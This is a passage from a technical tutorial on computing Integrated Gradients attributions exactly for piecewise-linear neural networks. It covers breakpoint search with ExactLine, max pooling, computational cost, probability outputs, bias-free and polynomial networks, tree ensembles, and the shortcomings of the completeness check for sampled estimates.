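The sign of h₁ − h₂ changes only between α = 1/3 and α = 1/2. The crossing is a fraction t = (1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4 of the way along that segment, so it lies at α = 1/3 + 0.4 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 0.4. The values of t and α are equal here by coincidence. Applying the formula to the whole line, on which h₁ − h₂ goes from −1 to 2, would wrongly give 1/3, because h₁ − h₂ does not rise at a constant rate.

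The path therefore has four segments.

| Segment | Units that are on | Gradient | Change in (x₁, x₂) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/3 | h₂ | (0, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | (0, 0) |
| 1/3 to 0.4 | h₁, h₂ | (0, 0) | (2/15, 1/15) | (0, 0) |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | h₁, h₂, F | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) |
| 0.5 to 1 | h₁, F | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Total | | | (2, 1) | (1.4, 0.6) |

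Up to α = 0.4, the final ReLU is off, so neither feature affects the output. Between 0.4 and 0.5, all three units are on, and x₁ has a gradient of 2 because it raises h₁ and lowers h₂. After 0.5, h₂ is off, which leaves a gradient of 1 for each feature. The attributions are (1.4, 0.6), which add up to F(2, 1) − F(0, 0) = 2 − 0 = 2.

Gradient times input gives a different answer. The gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 1), so the method returns (2, 1), which adds up to 3. The method extends the function x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct near the input, back to the baseline, where it equals −1 instead of the true output of 0. This overstates the rise by 1. The method also ignores the stretch where x₁ counted double.

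The cut at α = 1/3 required one extra gradient computation but did not change the result, because the gradient is (0, 0) on both sides of the cut.

### Max pooling and other layers

Image networks often contain max-pooling layers, which group their input values into small windows and pass on the largest value in each. While the same entry in each window stays the largest, the layer copies that entry, so it is linear. A breakpoint occurs when a different entry in a window becomes the largest.

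Sotoudeh and Thakur's method for a window is to follow the line from one change of leader to the next. Let m be the entry that is currently the largest. Entry i draws level with it at

αᵢ = (Qᵢ − Qₘ) / ((Rₘ − Qₘ) − (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)).

The next breakpoint is the smallest αᵢ that lies ahead of the current position and before the end of the line. The entry it belongs to becomes the new leader, and the calculation repeats from there. It can stop when the current leader is also the largest entry at R, because an entry that loses the lead cannot regain it when all the entries change at constant rates.

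For example, take a window with three entries that go from Q = (4, 1, 0) to R = (0, 2, 4).

| Entries | Level at | Largest entry at that point | Breakpoint? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| second and third | α = 1/3 | first | no |
| first and third | α = 1/2 | first and third | yes |
| first and second | α = 0.6 | third | no |

The first entry is largest until α = 1/2, and the third is largest after that. The second entry is never largest, so its crossings with the other two do not matter.

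The formula above follows Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof. Their pseudocode has Rᵢ − Qᵢ in place of Rₘ − Qₘ, apparently a misprint. An entry that changes at the same rate as the leader never overtakes it and makes the denominator zero, so the code has to skip it. If several entries reach the leader's value at the same α, the one that rises fastest becomes the new leader. The published pseudocode instead chooses the one with the lowest index, which can put the next breakpoint in the wrong place.

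Such ties are common at the start of the path. With a black baseline, the first convolution gives the same value at every position away from the image border, so all the entries in a window there start out equal. The program should then choose the tied entry that rises fastest as the first leader.

When a ReLU layer comes directly after max pooling, a change in which entry is largest sometimes has no effect on the output, because the ReLU turns any negative maximum into zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also give a combined rule for the two layers that leaves out these breakpoints.

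They describe a general rule for other piecewise-linear layers too. It requires a list of the flat boundaries between the layer's linear regions, each written as an equation N · z = c. If Q and R lie on opposite sides of a boundary, the line crosses it at

α = (c − N · Q) / (N · (R − Q)).

For a ReLU layer, the boundaries are zᵢ = 0, and this reduces to the earlier formula. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, has the same boundaries. Hard tanh limits values to the range from −1 to 1, so each unit has two boundaries and can add two breakpoints. For max pooling, the boundaries are zᵢ = zⱼ for every pair of entries in a window. On the window above, the general rule would cut the line at all three crossings, including the two that do not change which entry is largest. The attributions would still be right, but computing them would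 take two extra gradients.

Fujikawa and Sato show that an average of the k largest entries is also piecewise-linear. The sum of the k largest entries is the largest sum over all possible choices of k entries. The layer is therefore a maximum of finitely many linear functions, like max pooling.

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur) describes a software tool that includes ExactLine and supports fully connected, convolutional, ReLU, leaky ReLU, hard tanh and max-pooling layers. It also supports networks that branch, using a layer that joins the outputs of two others. The tool reads networks in ONNX, a widely used file format. Its function `network.exactline` takes the two ends of a line and returns the list of points, either as values of α or as inputs to the network. A helper class, `IntegratedGradientsHelper`, computes a network's IG for each input-baseline pair it is given.

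### Cutting wherever a unit switches

ExactLine's definition requires only that the network be linear along each segment, but IG requires the whole gradient to be constant there. Linearity along a segment fixes only how the output changes in the direction of the path. The gradient also describes how the output would change if the input moved off the path, and this can vary even when the output is linear along the path.

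The difference matters for the function

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 1),

with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 3). On the path, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the two terms cancel and the output is 0 throughout. A single segment from baseline to input therefore satisfies the definition. But both units switch on at α = 1/3, where x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the gradient changes there from (0, 0) to (1, −1).

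| Segments used | Calculation | Attributions | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/3 and 1/3 to 1 | (1, 1) × (0, 0) + (2, 2) × (1, −1) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | (3, 3) × (1, −1) | (3, −3) | 0 |

The products in the table are computed feature by feature. The first row is correct. The second uses the gradient at the midpoint for the whole path, including the first third, where the gradient is different.

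Both rows satisfy completeness, so checking the sum does not reveal the error. The same is true on any segment where the output is linear, because the change in output equals the dot product of the feature changes with the gradient at any interior point where the gradient exists. An error can only affect how that change is divided among the features.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's procedure avoids this problem. Their Theorem 4 states that if a network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the gradient is constant on every segment that the ReLU rule produces. This holds because the gradient depends on the input only through the on/off pattern of the units, as the matrix product above shows. The rule cuts the path wherever any unit switches, even if the output doesn't bend there, so the pattern and the gradient are constant on each segment. In the example, both units change sign between the two ends, so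 the rule cuts the path at α = 1/3, which gives the correct attributions.

The theorem does not cover a list shortened afterwards. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that one can reduce any valid list to a unique shortest one by deleting the endpoints that the definition does not require. The shortest list is enough to plot the output along a line, but shortening can delete an endpoint needed to compute IG exactly. In the example, the shortest list contains only the baseline and the input, which gives the wrong attributions (3, −3).

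Deleting a cut does harm only if at least two units switch at exactly the same α and their effects on the output cancel along the path. If only one unit switches, the gradient of F changes by a multiple of that unit's own gradient. The unit's value is changing along the path, since it crosses zero, so the slope of the output along the path also changes unless the multiple is zero. If the multiple is zero, the gradient has not changed and deleting the cut is harmless. Simultaneous switches whose effects cancel are unlikely for arbitrary weights. They are more plausible in a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, so identical patches of an image make their units switch together.

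Sotoudeh and Thakur report that on real networks their procedure usually returns the shortest list, so trying to shorten it has little benefit. Keeping every cut is safest. Anyone who wants fewer segments can compare the gradients on the two sides of a cut and merge the segments if the gradients are equal.

The theorem also assumes that the gradient exists between breakpoints, so it does not apply when the path runs along a region boundary, as the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does for max(x₁, x₂).

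### Checking the result

The simplest check is completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended this check for sampled IG, where a small gap between the two is normal. With exact segments, the gap should be no larger than rounding error, and a larger one points to a mistake in the program.

For instance, suppose the program processed only the first layer in the two-layer example and missed the breakpoint at 0.4. The midpoint of the segment from 1/3 to 1/2 would be about 0.417, where the gradient is (2, 1). The attributions would be (1.67, 0.67), which sum to 2.33 instead of 2. A completeness gap of 0.33 is far too large to be rounding error.

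The check also detects a reversed subtraction. The formula for exact IG printed in *SyReNN* subtracts the end of each segment nearer the input from the end nearer the baseline, which flips the sign of every attribution. In the example, this would give (−1.4, −0.6), which sums to −2 instead of 2.

Completeness cannot catch every mistake, as the example with the two cancelling terms showed. A stricter check is to run the network on every point in the list and confirm that no ReLU's input is positive at one end of a segment and negative at the other. If this holds for every ReLU, none of them switches inside the segment. The inputs to the first ReLU layer change at a constant rate along the segment, so an input that does not have opposite signs at the two ends does not change sign in between. The inputs to the next ReLU layer then also change at a constant rate, and the same reasoning applies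 to each layer in turn. On the uncut path from (0, 0) to (3, 3), the input x₁ − 1 goes from −1 to 2, so the check correctly fails.

Another common error is to take gradients at breakpoints. There, the input to some ReLU is exactly zero and its gradient does not exist, but software returns a number anyway. Suppose it returns 0. In the two-layer example, the segment from 0.4 to 0.5 should contribute (0.4, 0.1).

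| Where the gradient is taken | Gradient returned | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left end, α = 0.4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Midpoint, α = 0.45 | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.1) |
| Right end, α = 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) |

Only the midpoint gives the right answer. It is also as far as possible from both ends, so a small error in a breakpoint's position is unlikely to put it in the wrong region.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the computed IG values are exact only up to rounding. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that rounding in ExactLine places a breakpoint slightly too early or too late. They found these errors small in practice and unlikely to cause meaningful problems.

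If a breakpoint's position is off by δ, the attribution to feature i changes by δ times the feature's total change, times the jump in its gradient at the breakpoint. In the two-layer example, the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (2, 1) at α = 0.4, and the features change by 2 and 1 in total. Placing the breakpoint at 0.401 would lower the attributions by 0.004 and 0.001. Ordinary rounding errors are many orders of magnitude smaller than this shift of 0.001. If two breakpoints are so close together that rounding puts their midpoint on the wrong side of one, the gradient there can be completely wrong, but the segment is so short that the effect on the attributions is usually negligible.

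When even this much numerical error is unacceptable, Sotoudeh and colleagues suggest replacing the floating-point numbers in their code with arbitrary-precision fractions. Computing the breakpoints in floating point and then confirming them with high-precision numbers takes less computation.

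## What the exact computation costs and which networks allow it

The running time and memory that exact IG needs depend mainly on how many segments the path has.

### The worst case

A ReLU layer with d units splits a straight line into at most d + 1 segments, because each unit adds at most one breakpoint. A second layer of the same width can split each of those segments in the same way, so two layers give at most (d + 1)² segments and l layers give at most (d + 1)^l. Sotoudeh and Thakur state this bound as O(d^l). With m max-pooling layers, each with w windows of s entries, the bound becomes O((d + ws)^(l+m)).

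For three layers of 100 units, the bound is 101³, or about a million segments. That is a lot, but far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns of 300 ReLUs, which we don't need to list when we follow a single line.

A network with carefully chosen weights can have exponentially many segments in its depth. Take the function

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy doubles the number of straight pieces, because the second copy goes up and down once while the first rises and once more while it falls. Ten copies in a row use 20 ReLUs and have 1,024 segments between 0 and 1.

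Such constructions are fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, and most of its linear pieces disappear.

### How many segments to expect

Hanin and Rolnick prove that when the weights and biases are random, as they are before training, the average number of linear regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of units. A unit adds a breakpoint only where its incoming value crosses zero. On a very short stretch of the line, the chance of a crossing is roughly the product of the stretch's length, the rate at which the value changes, and the probability density of a bias that puts the zero there. Ordinary initialisation keeps the last two factors from becoming very large in later layers, provided the layers are not too narrow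 for the network's depth, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints.

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, work out the constant for random networks with a single input and very wide layers. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the biases. The incoming value of a unit in layer ℓ, from the second layer on, crosses zero between inputs A and B on average

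(1/π) × [arctan(√2 B / (√ℓ σ_b)) − arctan(√2 A / (√ℓ σ_b))]

times. Over the whole number line the two arctangents differ by π, so the average is exactly one crossing per unit. A first-layer unit also has one, since its incoming value is a straight line. Nearly all these breakpoints survive to the output, so the expected number of breakpoints approaches the number of units.

A finite path has fewer crossings. Between 0 and 1, with σ_b = 1, the formula gives 0.25 crossings for a unit in the second layer and 0.15 for a unit in the eighth, so depth does not multiply the count here.

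The result also applies to lines through the origin in networks with many inputs. On such a line, the only input is α and the first-layer weights along it are again independent Gaussians, so the network behaves like a random network with one input.

In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, training had little effect on the number of regions a line crosses. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions exactly on lines through the origin and a random training image. Before training, the count was very close to the number of units. It dipped early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value through 20 epochs (passes through the training data). But these networks were small and the theorem assumes random weights, so for large trained networks the proportionality between regions and units is a rule of thumb.

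The same experiments show why it matters that the path is a line. In a network with three hidden layers of 64 units (192 in all), a line crosses on the order of 192 regions. A square cut from a plane through three MNIST images contained about 40,000 regions, close to 192².

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted segments for trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each path ran from a black baseline to a test image. Sotoudeh and colleagues later reported how long their tool took to find the breakpoints on 100 lines in each of the same three networks. The last column gives the average time per line, which is that total divided by 100.

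| Network | Average segments per path | Seconds per line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2,583 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 1.8 |
| Large | 14,065 | 6.2 |

The averages leave out images on which sampled IG needed more than 1,000 points to get close to the exact values, so they may understate the computation needed in the hardest cases. The averages are still far below the worst case. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most ReLUs never switch along a path, and that ExactLine often finished within seconds on networks with over 60,000 units.

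The number of segments also depends on how the network was trained and on the direction of the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared ordinary networks with networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, using short lines that started at a test image. The lines had up to five times as many segments in the ordinary networks for the same change in input. On MNIST, lines towards an adversarial example had a median of 1.36 times as many segments per unit length as lines in a random direction, so a path that ends at an adversarial baseline may take somewhat more computation than its length suggests.

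Two forward passes, one on the baseline and one on the input, give a first estimate of the number of breakpoints on the path. Each ReLU whose incoming value has opposite signs at the two ends must switch at least once, so the path has at least as many breakpoints as there are such ReLUs, unless several switch at the same α. In the two-layer example with input (2, 1), all three units change sign between the ends, and the path has exactly three breakpoints. The estimate can be too low, because a unit may switch on and off again in between.

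### Time and memory

The times in the table cover only the search for breakpoints. They exclude computing the gradients, which Sotoudeh and Thakur mention as a main reason some of their experiments took minutes instead of seconds. On the large network, exact IG needs about 14,000 gradients per image, while sampled IG usually needs 20 to 300. The gradients don't depend on each other, so software can compute them in batches. With 256 midpoints per batch, 14,065 segments take 55 batches.

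That much computation is practical for a few images, but averaging over 100 baselines takes much more, even for a single image. If those paths have about as many segments as the path from black, finding the breakpoints for the large network takes ten minutes, and 1.4 million gradients must then be computed.

ExactLine is much slower on networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that it took over an hour on large ImageNet networks, which they attribute to the max-pooling layers. A ReLU layer needs one sign test per unit on each segment, but a pooling window of s entries can need on the order of s² operations, because the largest entry can change up to s times and each change requires a new comparison with all the other entries. None of the networks measured for the table contained max pooling, so its times are a poor guide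 to the time needed for networks that do.

Memory is the other limit. ExactLine stores the current layer's values at every point on its list, and Sotoudeh and Thakur often needed hundreds of gigabytes on ImageNet-sized networks. For example, a layer with 64 feature maps of 224 by 224 holds 3.2 million values, or 12.8 megabytes in single precision, so storing them for 10,000 points takes 128 gigabytes.

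Their program avoids this by dividing the path and processing one part at a time. The attributions stay exact because adding a division point doesn't change the integral. Dividing the path saves memory but doesn't reduce computation.

Max pooling can be replaced with average pooling or with convolutions that skip positions. Both are linear and add no breakpoints, but the network then needs retraining. A graphics processor (GPU) should also speed up the computation, since each layer applies the same operation to every point on the list. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran their 2019 experiments on CPUs only. *SyReNN* spreads the work over several processor cores, but the 2021 paper on it still listed GPU support as future work.

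### Probabilities

The segment sum applies to piecewise-linear outputs, which excludes probabilities. For a classifier with two classes, a small correction makes it exact again.

With two classes, the softmax reduces to p_A = σ(z), where z = z_A − z_B and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The difference z is piecewise-linear, so ExactLine can find its segments. Take a segment that runs from α₀ to α₁, where z goes from z₀ to z₁ at a constant slope b, and let gᵢ be the constant value of ∂z/∂xᵢ there. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is σ′(z) gᵢ. Only σ′(z) varies along the segment, and since dz = b dα,

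∫ σ′(z(α)) dα = (σ(z₁) − σ(z₀)) / b,

where the integral runs from α₀ to α₁. The segment therefore contributes

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × gᵢ × (σ(z₁) − σ(z₀)) / b

to feature i. Because b = (z₁ − z₀)/(α₁ − α₀), this equals the segment's contribution to the logit difference, multiplied by the ratio (σ(z₁) − σ(z₀))/(z₁ − z₀).

Suppose that the output of the two-layer example is a logit difference z. Its segments then give the following attributions for the probability.

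| Segment | z at the ends | Probability at the ends | Ratio | Contribution to z | Contribution to the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.250 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.500, 0.622 | 0.245 | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.098, 0.024) |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5, 2 | 0.622, 0.881 | 0.172 | (1, 0.5) | (0.172, 0.086) |
| Total | | | | (1.4, 0.6) | (0.270, 0.111) |

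The attributions sum to 0.381, the rise in probability from 0.500 to 0.881. The share of x₁ rises from 70% to 71% because x₁ has its double effect where the probability is still close to 0.5 and the ratio is large.

On the first segment z does not change, so b = 0 and the formula would divide by zero. The ratio there is the sigmoid's slope at that z, σ′(0) = 0.25. Such segments can't be skipped, because the features can have non-zero contributions that cancel. With z = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 1) and a path from (0, 0) to (3, 3), the logit attributions are (2, −2) and the probability attributions are (0.5, −0.5), although the probability stays at 0.5 along the whole path. A program should also use the slope when z₁ and z₀ are nearly equal, since rounding error would otherwise dominate the ratio.

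With more than two classes there is generally no such simple formula, but the extra error can be made negligible with little added computation. Every logit is linear in α on a segment, so its value is known everywhere on the segment without running the network again. The products p_A pₖ can therefore be integrated numerically, to any precision, to give a weight wₖ for each rival class k. Each segment still needs only one backward pass, from Σₖ wₖ(z_A − zₖ) with the weights treated as constants. This pass gives the segment's whole contribution before multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

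All this requires the curved function to come last. If there is a curved unit inside the network, as in most language models, the values that reach the later layers are no longer linear in α, and the search for breakpoints fails.

### Networks without biases

A ReLU network without biases needs only one gradient, because IG from a zero baseline then equals gradient times input. Hesse and colleagues prove this from the scaling property F(αx) = αF(x), which holds for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

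α × ∂F/∂xᵢ (αx) = α × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x).

Dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x, so it is constant along the path from zero.

The formula for the number of crossings in random networks is consistent with this result. As σ_b shrinks, the crossings move towards the origin, and without biases they are all at the origin.

Hesse and colleagues extend the argument to functions with F(αx) = α^k F(x) for some k ≥ 1. The gradient then scales as α^(k−1) along the path, so its average is 1/k times its value at x, and IG equals gradient times input divided by k.

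ReLU, leaky ReLU, max pooling and average pooling all respond to scaling in the required way. Hard tanh is piecewise-linear but does not, because its bends stay at −1 and 1 when the input shrinks. The constants that batch normalisation adds act as biases, so they must also be removed.

One cannot delete the biases from a trained network without changing what it computes. Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases and compared their top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

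| Network | With biases | Without biases | Increase in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 3% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 2% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 19% |

They call the loss marginal, and it is small in percentage points. But the ResNet without biases makes about a fifth more errors, as shown in the last column, which divides the lost accuracy by the original error rate. They advise checking the effect on each network before relying on the method.

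The speed gain matters most when training itself uses attributions, for example to penalise a network for relying on unwanted features. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50 would take about 130 times as long with expected gradients and 32 baselines as with their method, which uses a single gradient. On a small medical data set, expected gradients needed about 32 baselines to match their method's accuracy, and did slightly better with more.

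They also confirmed that gradient times input equals IG in the networks without biases. It differed from sampled IG by 1.2% or less on average, which they attributed to sampling error. In the ordinary networks, the difference was between 79% and 98%.

The shortcut only works for a baseline of zero. For any other baseline, the path generally crosses region boundaries even if the network has no biases, so the exact computation requires locating the breakpoints. Image networks also commonly subtract the average colour of the training data from their inputs, in which case a baseline of zero represents that colour rather than black.

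Removing biases also restricts how a network can behave. It returns zero for every class on a zero input, and scaling an image's values to change its contrast never changes the predicted class. This is arguably an advantage for photographs, and the accuracy of a bias-free AlexNet stayed level as Hesse and colleagues lowered the contrast. It could be a serious handicap for medical measurements, where doubling every value describes a very different patient.

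### Polynomial networks

Breakpoints are not needed at all if the network is a polynomial. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built such a network for graphs, which are data made of nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. (Aumann–Shapley is the name in economics for the straight-path attribution that IG computes.) They started from a standard graph network called GIN and replaced each ReLU by

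z + θz²,

where θ is a learned number for each unit. They also replaced normalisation by a simple rescaling, so that everything else in the network is linear.

Each block can then at most double the degree of the polynomial, so after L blocks the output has degree at most 2^L in the input features, and its gradient has degree at most 2^L − 1. The features are linear in α along a straight path, so the gradient is a polynomial in α with the same degree bound.

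Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a method of numerical integration, integrates such polynomials without error. It takes a weighted average of the function at m specially placed points and is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. For m = 2, the points between 0 and 1 are about 0.211 and 0.789, with equal weights. Their cubes are about 0.009 and 0.491, which average to 0.25, the integral of α³ from 0 to 1. In general, 2^(L−1) points are enough for L blocks.

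Feng and colleagues used four blocks, so the gradient has degree at most 15 and eight points are enough. With eight points, the completeness gap in their experiments fell to rounding error. Unlike the shortcut for networks without biases, this method works from any baseline.

The polynomial network was 0.05 to 0.86 percentage points less accurate than GIN on four of five data sets and 0.72 points more accurate on the fifth. The gain and the smallest drop are within the variation between training runs. The other three drops exceed it, most clearly on a set of film-review sentences, where accuracy was 0.72 points lower and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2. The polynomial network also trained for longer on three of the data sets, in one case for 800 epochs compared with GIN's 100.

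Depth is the main obstacle to using the exact method more widely. Four blocks need only eight points, but ten would need 512 and twenty would need 524,288. Repeated squaring can also make the values inside a deep network very large, and Feng and colleagues do not claim that their rescaling prevents this in general. Their guarantee covers only logits, and it fails if the network contains a ReLU, a softmax or ordinary batch normalisation.

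### Tree ensembles

Many models for tabular data, such as loan applications, are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as "is x₁ above 1?", and returns a number determined by the answers. The ensemble adds these numbers, so its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the IG formula gives every feature zero. Completeness therefore fails whenever the output differs between the baseline and the input.

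A natural fix is to follow the path and credit each jump in the output to the feature that crossed its threshold at that point. For example, an ensemble might have two trees, one that adds 3 if x₁ is above 1 and one that subtracts 1 if x₂ is above 0.4. Along the path (2α, α) from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the output falls by 1 at α = 0.4, when x₂ crosses its threshold, and rises by 3 at α = 0.5, when x₁ crosses its threshold. The attributions are therefore (3, −1), which sum to the total change of 2.

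This takes little computation because each feature only rises or only falls along a straight path, so it crosses each threshold at most once. An ensemble of 500 trees with 31 tests each therefore has at most 15,500 jumps, and it has no layers that could multiply them.

The division of credit is less satisfactory when a tree combines several tests. Suppose a tree adds 4 only when x₁ is above 1 and x₂ is above 0.8. The output does not change when x₁ passes its threshold at α = 0.5, so x₂ receives all 4 when it passes its own at α = 0.8. Both features are necessary for the rise, and the Shapley value would give each of them 2. If the threshold for x₂ were 0.5, both features would cross at the same moment, and the rule would not determine how to divide the credit.

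In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) extended IG to models of this kind while at ZestFinance, a financial technology company. Their method covers mixed ensembles, which matter in lending because a single score may combine different types of model. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies a small set of axioms for such models.

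## Approximating the integral and checking the error

When exact IG is impossible or takes too much computation, users must use sampled gradients instead. They have to decide where to sample, how to weight the samples and how many are enough.

### Left, right, midpoint and trapezoid sums

The four usual rules divide the path into m equal steps and differ in where they evaluate the gradient. A left sum uses the start of each step, a right sum the end, and a midpoint sum the middle. A trapezoid sum averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. Neighbouring steps share an endpoint, so the trapezoid sum needs m + 1 gradients, with the first and last given half the weight of the others.

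For F(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) with baseline 0 and input 1, the gradient is 0 up to α = 0.3 and 1 after that, so the exact attribution is 0.7. With three steps, the rules give the following estimates.

| Rule | Values of α | Gradients | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 |
| Right | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 |
| Trapezoid | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.833 |

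At the same spacing, the trapezoid estimate is the average of the left and right estimates, so its error can't be larger than both of theirs, but it can be larger than one of them, as it is here. The trapezoid estimate also equals the left sum plus half the difference between the last gradient and the first, divided by m, so the two differ only in how they weight the gradients at the ends of the path.

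The endpoints of the path are easy to weight incorrectly. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) prints a formula for sampled IG that gives all m + 1 points the full weight 1/m. On a linear function, this makes every attribution too large by a factor of (m + 1)/m, or 10% with ten steps.

On a smooth function, doubling the number of steps halves the error of a left or right sum but cuts the error of a midpoint or trapezoid sum to about a quarter. This is the usual reason for preferring the midpoint and trapezoid rules, and it depends on smoothness. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) claims this accuracy for the midpoint rule only for "sufficiently smooth scores and paths". *IGU-LoRA* (2026), which applies IG to a network's weights, assumes that the gradient is twice continuously differentiable along the path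 to bound the trapezoid error.

The gradient of a ReLU network is discontinuous. If it jumps by J at a breakpoint, then for a feature that changes by 1 along the path, the jump adds an error of up to J/m to a left or right sum, and up to J/(2m) to a midpoint or trapezoid sum. All four errors shrink in proportion to 1/m, so the midpoint and trapezoid rules only halve the worst-case error. More refined rules don't help. Simpson's rule, which fits a parabola through each group of three points, is very accurate on smooth functions, but a single jump can cause an error of 2J/(3m).

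The errors from many breakpoints partly cancel, but how well they cancel varies by feature. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) found that the estimates for all features converged at a similar rate on a smooth statistical model of wine data. This is not guaranteed on a ReLU network, where one feature's attribution can be nearly right while another's is badly wrong.

### The stopping rule

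The usual stopping rule uses the completeness check. Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to add steps if the sum of the attributions differs from the output change by more than about 5%. Others fix an absolute tolerance, such as the 0.015 on a probability used by Bhat and Raychowdhury.

This is still the standard advice. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), written for banks that must explain changes in their forecasts, recommends monitoring the completeness gap and reducing it with more steps or a better integration rule. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used the gap to choose 500 to 1,000 steps for language models.

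A small gap does not mean that the attributions are right. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.8),

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The first feature starts to raise the output at α = 0.3 and the second starts to lower it at α = 0.8. The exact attributions are (0.7, −0.2), which add up to 0.5.

A left sum with two steps takes gradients at α = 0 and α = 0.5. They are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the estimate is (0.5, 0). Its entries also add up to 0.5, so the completeness gap is zero and the user has no reason to take more samples. But the first attribution is too small by 0.2, and the second is 0 even though that feature lowered the output by 0.2.

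The other rules have the same problem. With two steps, a right sum gives (1, −0.5), a midpoint sum gives (0.5, 0) and a trapezoid sum gives (0.75, −0.25). Each pair adds up to exactly 0.5.

More steps bring the attributions closer to the exact values, but the gap does not show how close they are. The last column of the next table is the sum of the two features' absolute errors divided by 0.9, the sum of the absolute exact attributions.

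| Steps (left sum) | Attributions | Completeness gap | Relative error over the features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 44% |
| 3 | (0.667, 0) | 0.167 | 26% |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 44% |
| 8 | (0.625, −0.125) | 0 | 17% |
| 16 | (0.688, −0.188) | 0 | 3% |

Three steps give the largest gap in the table, a third of the output change, yet the attributions are more accurate than with two or four. The gap is zero for every even number of steps because the breakpoints are exactly 0.5 apart, which gives the two features equal and opposite errors. Someone who starts with two steps and keeps doubling would never see a gap.

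### Why the gap misses these errors

Let eᵢ be the estimated attribution of feature i minus its exact attribution. The exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so

(sum of the estimated attributions) − (F(x) − F(x′)) = Σᵢ eᵢ.

The completeness gap is the absolute value of the right-hand side. In the two-step example, the errors are −0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.

Feng and colleagues prove that the completeness gap of sampled IG equals the error of the numerical integral, and they use this to justify measuring the gap in place of the sampling error. The theorem is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it, because the integral is of dF/dα, the rate at which the output changes along the path, which combines all the features. In the example, dF/dα is 1 between α = 0.3 and α = 0.8 and 0 elsewhere. Two samples happen to integrate that function exactly, although they get both of its parts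 wrong.

(Feng and colleagues assume that F is continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU networks. The identity above needs only completeness, so it holds for them too, with the same limitation.)

Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, acknowledge that positive and negative errors offset each other in the sum, so the gap is only a lower bound on the total error. They still consider it a useful proxy because very inaccurate attributions should have large gaps on average. This argument is reasonable for comparing two sampling methods over thousands of images, but weaker for deciding whether the attributions for one image are accurate enough.

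The gap is also useless for comparing methods that satisfy completeness by construction. Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for methods that have completeness as an axiom. One example is IDGI, a modification of IG that Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) introduced to remove noise from saliency maps. At each step, IDGI divides the actual change in output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients, so the attributions add up to the correct total with any number of steps, even one.

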